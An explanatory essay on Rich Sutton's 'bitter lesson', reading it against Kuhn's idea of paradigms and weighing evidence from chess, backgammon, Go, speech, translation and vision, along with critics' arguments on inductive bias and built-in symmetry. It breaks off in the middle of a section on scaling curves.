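# Search and learning as machine learning's lasting paradigm, and what automated research would do to it

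## What the bitter lesson says and what a paradigm is

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation end up beating methods that rest on human knowledge of a problem, and by a large margin. Rich Sutton drew this conclusion from seventy years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, the part of AI in which programs acquire their behaviour from data or experience instead of having a programmer write it out. The essay's title has become a slogan. Sonya Huang, a host of Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, told Sutton that it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

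Some readers take Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to describe a paradigm in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense. They see search and learning as the lasting framework of machine learning, and each new neural network design as routine work within it. But Sutton claimed less than this reading suggests, and Kuhn used "paradigm" in several senses.

### A program that learns a board game

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opposing discs that they trap. Good players know that nobody can ever flip a disc in a corner. A programmer can use this knowledge by making the program add 25 points for every corner it holds when it scores a position. This is built-in structure, knowledge of the domain that a designer puts in by hand.

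Search works differently. The program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each reply to that, scores the positions at the end and plays the move that leads to the best one it can force. If each side has about ten legal moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining 10^*d* positions: ten thousand for four moves, a million for six. A hundred times as much computation therefore buys two more moves of foresight. (Programmers have tricks for skipping hopeless lines, which stretch the depth but leave the exponential growth in place.)

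A program that learns finds the number itself instead of using the 25 points. It might score a position as V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄, where xᵢ is +1 if the program's own disc is on square *i*, −1 if the opponent's is, and 0 if the square is empty. The weights wᵢ are the program's parameters. The program plays thousands of games against itself, and after each one it adjusts the weights slightly to bring V closer to the actual result. The corner weights grow large even though no one told the program that corners matter. Researchers call this kind of score a value function.

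The layout of that formula is its architecture, which training doesn't change. A plain weighted sum is a poor architecture for Othello because it can't represent that a square beside a corner is dangerous while the corner is empty and harmless once you own it. A neural network can represent this because it stacks many such sums with a non-linear step between them. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector everywhere on the board. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, lets each part of the input draw on every other part, using weights it computes anew for each input. An architecture is therefore a mild form of built-in structure. Convolution, for example, assumes that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears, which is sensible for photographs but doubtful near the edge of an Othello board.

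Compute is the amount of computation used, whether for looking ahead during play, for self-play during training, or for the experiments a researcher runs to choose between architectures.

Without the corner bonus, the same program could play a different board game once someone supplied the rules, and that is roughly what makes a method general. Generality is a matter of degree, though, and this program still depends on people for the rules. In games and formal mathematics, a program has an exact model of how each step changes the situation, as Sutton pointed out in the Sequoia Capital interview. He thinks the field has not yet produced a system that learns such a model for itself and then plans with it.

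### The argument step by step

Sutton starts from the claim that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a regular exponential rate. In the 2026 interview, he illustrated the rate by assuming that the compute a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, which comes to about a hundredfold in ten years. At that pace, the budget buys four times as much compute at the end of a three-year project as at its start. A researcher can tolerably treat compute as constant for the length of a doctoral thesis, but over a career that approximation is terrible.

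Sutton argues that most researchers have worked as if compute were constant. In that case, putting in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system, so that is what they do. He concedes that knowledge and compute need not conflict in principle, but says they do in practice. Time spent on one can't be spent on the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it less able to use more compute.

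He then draws four observations from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because people watched a human-centred approach they favoured lose.

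The argument depends on the third of the four observations, that built-in knowledge gives a program a head start but slows its later improvement. Suppose a handcrafted Othello program has a playing strength of 1,800 and gains 20 points with every doubling of compute, while a self-taught rival starts at 1,400 and gains 60. The gap of 400 closes by 40 points per doubling, so the rival catches up after ten doublings, or fifteen years at 18 months each. For nearly all of that time, anyone comparing the two would correctly report that the handcrafted program plays better. But if the corner rule had simply added 400 points and left the rate of improvement at 60, the handcrafted program would stay ahead for ever and there would be no lesson. Sutton's remark about complicated methods is a rough explanation of why built-in knowledge might slow improvement. For the rest he relies on the historical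 record, so his argument is an induction from cases, and the choice of cases could bias its conclusion.

One of the essay's two conclusions concerns the power of methods that keep improving as compute becomes very large. Sutton names just two that "seem to scale arbitrarily", search and learning. He does not prove that either will scale forever, or argue that no third such method can exist.

The other conclusion is about what to build. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. These belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless. Designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture such complexity, and leave the search for good approximations to those methods. In the Othello case, that means omitting the corner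 bonus and including the self-play procedure that discovers it.

Taken literally, this advice is hard to reconcile with one of Sutton's own examples. He praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution builds in assumptions about space and symmetry, which are both on his list of things to leave out. The charitable reading, which is probably right, is that systems with less built in overtake systems with more, given time and compute. His cases don't show that it is best to build in nothing at all.

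### The 26-word version

In 2026 Sutton stated the bitter lesson in a 26-word post on X. When asked for its essence in the Sequoia Capital interview, he recalled the post from memory, so its exact wording may differ. He said that AI researchers have often let human knowledge distract them, and that people should instead focus on learning methods that scale with computation, "like search and like learning".

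Sutton's restatement differs from the 2019 version mostly in emphasis. It drops the history and the falling price of compute and keeps the advice. His comments around it matter more, since they rule out two popular misreadings: that the lesson makes clever algorithms unnecessary and that it opposes prior knowledge. "You need fancy algorithms", he said, provided that they scale. He also repeated the concession from the start of the essay, that a system can begin with some knowledge and go on to learn more, and blamed the dispute on people who wanted existing knowledge to prevail.

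When a host, Alfred Lin, suggested the phrase "rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed "data" to human input. This is why he counts large language models, which learn from text that people wrote, as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. Unlike many people who invoke the lesson, Sutton doesn't use it to mean simply "use more data and a bigger model".

### Kuhn's paradigms

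Before Kuhn, a paradigm was mostly a tool for teaching languages. Kindi explains in *Paradigm* that it was a model word pupils learned so that they could conjugate other verbs or decline other nouns the same way. Kuhn, who trained as a physicist and became a historian of science, applied the idea to research in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools for solving them. Normal science is the work of solving those puzzles without questioning the paradigm. For centuries, astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and fitted the planets' paths with circles upon circles. When the fit was poor, they adjusted the circles, and they doubted the astronomer's skill before they doubted the scheme. Kuhn called the especially worrying unsolved puzzles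 anomalies. When scientists lose confidence that their paradigm can deal with these anomalies, the field is in crisis. If a rival paradigm then takes over, as Copernicus's eventually did, that is a scientific revolution. Kuhn added that work under the old paradigm and work under the new are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for comparing them.

One episode in Sutton's essay somewhat resembles this. After a computer used massive search to beat the world chess champion in 1997, the researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game objected that people do not play chess that way. They were judging programs by their likeness to human thought rather than by games won, the standard used by the researchers who relied on search.

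Kuhn's idea of a paradigm fits machine learning only loosely. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was writing about natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, and did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. Machine learning is largely engineering. Its practitioners make the things they study, and engineers can use two designs side by side, as they do with cars and trains, whereas Kuhn's physicists had to choose between two accounts of nature. So a new kind of network can become dominant without anyone concluding that the old kind was false.

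### What might lie beneath a paradigm

If something underlying stays the same while architectures change, Kuhn's basic picture has no obvious name for it. Three philosophers offer candidates.

Margaret Masterman, of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, admired Kuhn but found his central term, "paradigm", obscure. In *The Nature of a Paradigm*, Masterman (1970) counted 21 ways in which he used the word, a tally that Widowfield (2022) mentions in *Paradigm Shifts in Religious Studies (Part 2)*. She grouped them into three main senses. A metaparadigm is a view of the world that is broader than any theory and comes before it. A sociological paradigm is a set of habits that an observer could describe before any theory exists. A construct-paradigm can be as simple as a single piece of apparatus, if it lets puzzle-solving begin.

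In the construct sense, the transformer is itself a paradigm, because it is a device that thousands of researchers have used to solve puzzles. Replacing it would be a change of paradigm in that sense but could leave the metaparadigm unchanged. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a new architecture and still disagree about whether it is a "paradigm shift". Masterman's own view is a little awkward for anyone who treats the bitter lesson as a metaparadigm, because she did not think that sense was the one that mattered philosophically. She held that a paradigm is an artefact for solving puzzles and "not a metaphysical world-view".

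Imre Lakatos, whose essay on research programmes appeared in the same 1970 volume as Masterman's chapter, proposed a different structure. Scientists in a programme share a hard core of claims that they have agreed not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change whenever results go against the programme. In machine learning, the hard core might be the claim that methods which scale with compute win, and the belt would be the current architectures, training objectives and data. Lakatos considered a programme progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. This test is useful because a common complaint about a framework as wide as "search and learning" is that it rules nothing out.

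Larry Laudan thought Lakatos's hard core was too rigid. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he described research traditions, which consist of general assumptions about what a field studies and how to study it. Theories come and go within a tradition, and the assumptions can also change gradually without ending it. On this view, "learning" could come to mean something quite different from fitting a network once to a fixed body of text, and the tradition of search and learning would continue. On Lakatos's view, the same change would end the programme if it meant giving up the hard core.

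### The Kuhnian reading as three claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton writes of methods, approaches and meta-methods, but never uses the word "paradigm". A meta-method is a procedure built into a machine, whereas a metaparadigm is an outlook that researchers share. Calling search and learning the paradigm of machine learning is therefore an interpretation of Sutton, and it combines three claims.

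1. General methods win. In the long run, methods that exploit growing compute beat methods that depend on human knowledge of the domain.
2. Architectural change is normal science within them. A move from convolutional networks to transformers solves puzzles inside the framework and leaves the framework alone.
3. This will continue. Whatever comes next will also be a form of search and learning.

Only the first is plainly Sutton's thesis. It is a generalisation about the past, and more cases could strengthen or weaken it.

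The second claim is about classification, and the essay gives it some indirect support. Sutton describes speech recognition moving from hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract to hidden Markov models (a statistical method for sequences) and then to deep learning, which he calls "the most recent step in this consistent direction". He therefore treats two very different techniques as part of one trend. But when his company Oak Lab launched in July 2026, he said that current deep learning methods need "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). His co-founder Khurram Javed calls their approach "a different paradigm" in the Sequoia Capital interview. They still want to build a system that learns, so they could keep the first and third claims and reject the second, at least for changes as deep as the one they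 have in mind.

The third claim is a forecast. It holds only if compute keeps getting cheaper, or at least more plentiful, and nobody finds a method that scales just as well and is neither search nor learning. The historical record cannot guarantee either condition, but some writers are very confident in the forecast. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* sees no reason to exempt AI research from the lesson, and predicts that models will eventually rework the weights of neural networks with no human involved. Its title announces a new paradigm while its text treats the bitter lesson as unchanged, which is coherent only if "paradigm" there means something smaller than the underlying framework.

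People can also accept other combinations of these claims. Someone might agree that general methods have won every contest so far but still consider the transformer a revolution, because it changed which problems researchers worked on and what they counted as a solution. Someone else might accept the first two claims but expect progress to stall when the money for ever larger computers runs out. A third person might accept the second claim without the first, crediting past victories to the ingenuity of the people who designed the networks while regarding each new network as routine work.

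## The case that search and learning are the lasting paradigm

The case that search and learning are machine learning's lasting paradigm depends on three claims: general methods win, new architectures are routine work within those methods, and this will continue. Supporters usually begin with board games, where playing strength is easy to measure. Over two decades, designers removed one piece of human knowledge after another from the best programs.

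### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a win by search. Hsu (1999), one of its designers, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that an original goal of the project was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine had 480 custom chess chips and examined 126 million positions a second on average in the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could search all lines of play to a depth of about 12 half-moves, and it followed forcing sequences further.

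An earlier version of Deep Blue with 216 chips lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and the new version won 3.5–2.5. The new version had more hardware, but Campbell and colleagues report that they thought the search was good enough after 1996 and spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. It grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, most of which the team made and tuned by hand. One hand-made feature, for rooks behind pawns that could capture, was critical in the second game. Grandmasters also wrote an opening book of some 4,000 positions.

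Deep Blue was a hybrid. It shows that chess needed search on a huge scale, but not whether it also needed the 8,000 features. Later programs did not use those features, which makes them a better test.

### TD-Gammon

Deep search is little use in backgammon because the dice create several hundred possible continuations on each player's turn, so a program has to evaluate positions well instead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares two programs that Gerald Tesauro built to learn this in different ways. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and used hand-crafted features such as the strength of a blockade, while TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself.

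Its training method, temporal difference learning, uses each estimate to correct the ones before it. Let Yₜ be the network's estimate of the outcome at move *t*. After the next move, the weights *w* change by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t.

If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the earlier positions probably deserved higher scores, and the gradient ∇Yₖ gives the change in the weights that would raise them. The constant α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for older positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

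Tesauro first gave the network only the raw board. After 200,000 games against itself, a network with 40 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) played about as well as Neurogammon. Self-play had made up for the lack of both expert games and expert features. He then added the expert features, and the program became far stronger than any before it. Against top human players, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.0, which had more training and a shallow search, lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that TD-Gammon beat the world's best players, but Tesauro's own results were closer to a draw.

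This evidence is mixed. Learning alone matched hand-built knowledge, but on the computers of the early 1990s a program that combined the two was still better than one that only learned. That fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. Evidence for the long-term half of his claim came later, from Go.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) points out that chess has 400 possible positions after one move by each player, while Go has more than 130,000. Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, says the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it. Go programs improved markedly after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a move's value by sampling many continuations,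 sampling the promising ones more.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks trained on records of human games. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

AlphaGo Zero did without the human games and learned from self-play alone. Thompson and colleagues give it an Elo rating of 5,135, against 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. In the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, so a gap of 1,335 works out at about one point in 2,200 games. (Ratings from such different pools of players are only loosely comparable, but nobody doubts the direction.)

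A Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this fact in training. Its successor, AlphaZero, didn't, but *Learning to Play* reports that it was still slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero. The same design also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

In chess, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, searched 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero was still the stronger program. Each position it searched required a pass through a large neural network, so it wasn't simply using less computation. It had shifted much of its computation from looking further ahead to evaluating positions better, and later engines combined the two.

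AlphaZero needed an exact simulator of the game to search with, but MuZero searched without being given the rules, using a model it had learned of what its moves would lead to. It roughly matched AlphaZero at board games, and the main gain was that the same method could also learn Atari video games, though each game still needed its own training run. MuZero is a small exception to Sutton's remark that the field hasn't produced a system that learns a model of its world and plans with it, though he presumably has in mind worlds much larger than a video game.

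At every step from AlphaGo on, designers removed human knowledge, and playing strength rose or stayed the same. When Patel brought up AlphaZero's superiority to AlphaGo, Sutton attributed it to the program learning from experience and using no human knowledge. That conclusion is probably too hasty, because Patel had just mentioned that the architecture was different too, and the final ratings don't show how much each change contributed. The sequence does prove that none of the discarded knowledge was necessary.

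It also gives some support to the claim that new architectures are routine work. Sutton described AlphaGo as in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, plus an innovation in how it searched. The network changed from 40 hidden units to a deep convolutional design, but both systems learned a value function and searched with it.

### Speech, translation and vision

Supporters also rely on evidence from messier fields than games. A sceptic could say that search and learning succeed in games because the rules are short and the score is clear.

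Speech recognition's move from hand-coded knowledge to hidden Markov models goes back to a competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored in the 1970s. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the parts of a phoneme, each of which produces various sounds with certain probabilities. The program looks for the word sequence W that maximises P(sounds | W) × P(W), where the first term is how likely those words are to sound like that and the second is how likely anyone is to say them. It estimates both from data, so nobody has to write a rule for how a "t" changes after an "s". People still chose the states, but neural networks later replaced more of this hand design, using far more computation and data. Sutton gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show how large the improvements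 were.

Machine translation provides better quantitative evidence. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation quality rose steadily as his team enlarged the training text. Each doubling of the text raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by about the same amount. Other researchers successfully used grammatical structure to improve translation when text was scarce, and Google tried the promising ideas at full scale. Yet Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when the company retired it, and that line of research had left no lasting invention based on syntax or semantics.

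This may be the clearest example of knowledge that helps early and stops helping later, because the same ideas were tested with little data and with a lot. But Saphra and colleagues complicate it by pointing out that neural networks abruptly ended the statistical method's decade of dominance, which nobody could have predicted from that method's smooth scaling curve.

Computer vision also changed suddenly. For years researchers designed features by hand, such as SIFT, which describes distinctive patches of an image. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its own features, cut the top-5 error on the ImageNet recognition contest to 15.3%. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among a model's five best guesses. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) reports that AlexNet beat earlier models by more than ten percentage points.

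### Four explanations of the pattern

Supporters think search and learning's long run of wins has causes, though it could be a coincidence of the period. Sutton's essay offers four causes, which lead to different expectations about automated research.

One reason for the bitter lesson is that compute gets cheaper and researchers don't. Thompson and colleagues report, for example, that the computing power of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, grew by about 48% a year between 1956 and 2017, while its staff shrank from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. At that growth rate, computing power increases more than a thousandfold in 18 years. A method that improves with more compute therefore has a large advantage over one that needs more expert hours, even if each of those hours is very valuable. This reason would weaken if research labour ever became as plentiful as compute.

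Built-in knowledge also gets in the way of later improvement. The builders of Deep Blue ran into this with an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2. Its chips couldn't recognise bishops on opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely, so the team added a software patch. According to Campbell and colleagues, the patch slowed the whole system and caused numerous anomalies in the search. In ordinary chess software too, a more sophisticated evaluation takes longer to run, so the program searches fewer moves ahead. The knowledge may also be wrong. Tesauro notes that over 20 years backgammon experts came to reject beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. TD-Gammon, which no one had taught those beliefs, found a few strategies that a former world champion considered better than the usual human play.

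Sutton also blames researchers' attachment to their own approach, though he told Patel he was speculating. Tesauro is a counterexample, since he trained Neurogammon on expert games and then wrote the program that made it obsolete. At most, attachment explains why some fields took so long to change. It comes from human careers, so AI systems that do research may not have it.

The last explanation is that the world is too complex to write down. Chess experts put enough of their knowledge into 8,000 features to help beat a champion, but Go experts couldn't do the same, even though Go has simpler rules. Outside games the problem is much worse. Patel gave the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what the clients prefer and how the company works. Sutton answered that the world is so big that nobody could supply all of this in advance, which he calls the big world hypothesis.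 If it is right, cheap research labour wouldn't make hand-built systems succeed, although a large enough workforce might write down much more than the Deep Blue team did. The case that the paradigm will last depends on this explanation more than on the other three, but the record from games is weak evidence for it because games are small worlds.

### How much of the progress came from compute

Thompson and colleagues tried to put a number on compute's contribution. They collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs since 1957 and of Go programs since 1990, and fitted a line of the form

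Elo = a + b log₁₀(computing power).

The slope *b* was 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute for chess and 246 for Go, so a program with ten times the compute should score about 80% against its predecessor. When the designers of Deep Blue planned their hardware, they had estimated a similar gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs and 49% among the Go programs.

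The compute that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. At 242 Elo points per power of ten, that implies a gain of 34 points a year, close to the actual average of 37.6.

They found high shares in other fields too: 73% to 94% in weather forecasting, depending on how many days ahead the forecast was, 87% in protein folding and 85% in oil exploration. The last two figures are shaky, because the protein result rests on five data points and the oil result covers only BP, after the researchers dropped three other companies for thin or implausible data.

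Even the chess result needs care, because faster machines arrived alongside better algorithms. A regression of strength on compute attributes the gains from both to compute, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to use the extra power. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 desktop processor would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. That is hard to reconcile with leaving only 12% for everything other than compute. Their measure of computing power in chess, positions per second, is also a problem, because by that measure AlphaZero was hundreds of times less powerful than the engine it beat.

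They defend the causal claim by citing experiments. Forecasters at NOAA, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such experiments are good evidence that more compute helps, but they don't show how much of past progress came from compute.

The weather result also shows that the study measured something different from what Sutton claimed. Weather models solve physical equations for the atmosphere, so they rely heavily on human knowledge, yet they have scaled well for decades. A large share for compute therefore doesn't prove that general methods beat methods built on knowledge. Testing that would require comparing how fast the two kinds of method improve as compute grows, and the translation example comes closer to doing so than any of these regressions.

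The same equation also gives a reason to doubt that the pattern will last, because each equal gain in strength requires multiplying compute. Thompson and colleagues warn that as hardware progress slows, each gain will cost so much more than the last that many fields may stop paying for it.

### Twenty years of vision papers

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* measures whether researchers came to accept Sutton's advice. It covers papers from 2005 to 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models read the titles and abstracts of about 200 papers from each year and scored them from 0 to 10 on five principles drawn from Sutton's essay, such as learning over engineering and scalability with computation.

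The scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise in the same way. Papers that followed the principles more closely tended to attract more citations, but the link was weak. The total score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations in most years, and the highest share was 17%, in 2015.

At most, this shows that a research community changed its habits, which can happen because a method works or because it is fashionable. No human experts checked the scores, and it is hard to tell from an abstract how much hand-tuning went into a system. The flat score for search is especially hard to interpret. The instructions to the language models listed gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, as an example of a search algorithm. Under that definition almost every deep learning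 paper does search, so its score should have risen sharply along with the score for learning. The word "search" seems loose enough that the three language models and the researchers who wrote the instructions may have used it differently.

### Reasoning models and the return of search

For several years, language models improved mostly through learning, as developers trained larger networks on more text. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 (2024) was an early example, gave search a larger role. They write out long intermediate work before answering, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

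Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in ten. If it makes *n* independent attempts and something can reliably pick out a correct one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 88% for 20 attempts. The network hasn't changed, so the extra success comes from generating candidates and keeping the best, just as Deep Blue's strength came from examining more lines of play. When the developers then train the model on its successful attempts, learning makes the next round of search more efficient, much as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero. Supporters see this as Sutton's two methods, search and learning, applied in a new setting.

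The term "search" fits less well for a model that writes only one long chain of reasoning. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* likens o1's work at answer time to AlphaGo's tree search, but only in an untested remark in its conclusion. AlphaGo kept an explicit tree of moves with a value for each. A reasoning model produces text, and it resembles search when it behaves as Patel described, rejecting its approach as wrong halfway through a mathematics problem and starting again with another. The model is then proposing and rejecting candidates, whereas simply working through a long derivation uses more compute but is search only in a loose sense.

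Still, reasoning models are some evidence for the paradigm. Lakatos thought a research programme was healthy if it led to new predictions that came true. Someone who read Sutton's essay in 2019 could have predicted that language models built almost entirely on learning would eventually benefit from search too. That prediction would have been risky, and reasoning models would have confirmed it.

Researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", because they rely on general principles alone, and called methods with human knowledge built in "strong". Much of the field turned to strong methods in the 1970s. "I think the weak methods have just totally won", Sutton told Patel in 2025, though he admitted that he had always been rooting for them. His verdict is hard to dispute for hand-written rules in Go, speech or translation. But "totally" goes too far, because the record also includes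 systems with human knowledge built in, such as Deep Blue's features and the physics in weather models. Sutton's own doubts about language models also make the win less complete than it sounds. He was more modest about the future than some of his readers, telling Patel that the bitter lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70.

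## The case that built-in structure keeps its place

Sutton's critics argue that people never stopped supplying knowledge to AI systems, but moved it from hand-written rules into network architectures, training data, chips and the software around a model. They think his history leaves out most of that work. Few of them defend hand-written rules for Go or translation.

### Brooks, Marcus, Welling and the physicists

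The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He started with image recognition, where convolution builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. He thought that making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He also complained that designers had left out the human ability to recognise colours under different lighting. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Developers could fix it by collecting more labelled photographs, but someone has to choose and label them, and Brooks considers that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the colour correction directly.

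His own lesson is that researchers should count the total cost of a solution. That includes the people who design the architecture, the training procedure and the special chips, as well as the electricity. (The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, he noted, against 20 for a human brain.)

The convolution example has become much less convincing. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from every other. According to *the bitter lesson six years on*, it reached the top results once its developers trained it on more than 300 million images. Brooks was right that learning the assumption built into convolution takes a lot of resources, but Google had enough of them to do it.

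Brooks's accounting of human effort holds up better. In slides for a March talk, Rogers (2026) asks why, if compute is the solution, developers must also scale up data, and why they adjust the mix of training data to suit benchmarks, which takes human work. But the total effort also depends on how often people can reuse that work. Deep Blue's 8,000 features were useless outside chess, while engineers use transformers for text, photographs and proteins. Brooks makes a good case that human ingenuity moved to other parts of the work, but he doesn't show that each new task needs as much of it as before.

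In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that its game-playing programs started from a blank slate. He argued that people had given them tree search, the rules and a network suited to a board. MuZero later searched without being given the rules, but its tree search was still built in. Marcus wants researchers to work out what innate machinery a learner needs. His candidates include ways of representing objects, places and causes, which overlap with Sutton's list of things to leave out.

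The machine learning researcher Max Welling agreed with much of Sutton's essay but thought it neglected data. In *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019), he argued that designers can rely on the data when they have enough, and need human knowledge to fill the gaps when they don't. AlphaGo's developers had enough because a perfect simulator could produce as many games as they wanted, but hospitals have no such simulator for patients.

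The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen collected other reactions, including one from the high-energy physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid of points. Cranmer said that ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless there but works when researchers enforce the theory's symmetries, and that learning without enforcing them seems to take far more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and added that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically".

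Rezende's remark is the most useful of these objections because it predicts where built-in structure should last. A physicist can write down exactly how the forces in a molecule change when it turns, but nobody can write an equation for a good Go position. Nielsen's own objection is that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win, which could mean in five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach, if tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue, though he admits he has no evidence.

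### Why a learner cannot start from nothing

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data. Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way, and a learner has seen the result of six of the eight possible settings. The lamp could be on or off in each of the other two, so four combinations of results remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both settings right in one of these combinations, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Averaged over all four, it gets half its predictions right, the same as flipping a coin, even if it has found an elegant pattern in the six results it saw.

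The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. Averaged over every way the world could be, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen. A method can do better only by giving some worlds more weight than others, and that weighting is its bias.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) argues that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs: the data, and a model that represents a bias. A researcher can then defend the choice of model for the problem at hand. The theorems seem to leave every algorithm equally unjustified, the paper argues, because algorithms are pictured as purely data-driven, with any bias hidden inside. In *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Li (2022) reports a similar view from the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, who calls it a fallacy that more data and less structure wins, because structure is always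 present, even in gradient descent.

This rules out building in nothing at all, which Sutton never clearly advocated. But it doesn't vindicate his critics, because the theorems don't establish how much bias a learner needs or how specific it must be. A learner that simply prefers short rules would do well with many lamps while knowing nothing about lamps, and even untrained language models tend to favour simple sequences over complicated ones. Sutton and his critics disagree about whether narrower biases, such as those about molecules or photographs, keep helping as compute grows, which only experiments can settle.

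People who choose an architecture often can't say what bias they are choosing. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) points out that researchers have no precise way to compare architectures except by testing them, and gives the example of ReLU and GeLU, two common versions of the non-linear step in a network. Matching an architecture to a dataset is largely trial and error. Brooks counts this as human intelligence going into the algorithm. It is human work, but much of it looks more like searching by hand than writing down knowledge.

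### Symmetry as compute grows

If you rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if its outputs transform in the same way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g and input x. Designers can guarantee this through the architecture, or they can train an ordinary network on rotated copies of each example, which is called data augmentation.

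If built-in symmetry only saves data, its advantage should fade as data become plentiful. Yan (2025), in *Bias is the Absence of Data*, quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying that most methods which fail to help at scale are "extra training data in disguise". To test this, researchers train networks with a range of compute budgets C and fit their error L to a curve,

L = F · C^(−γ).

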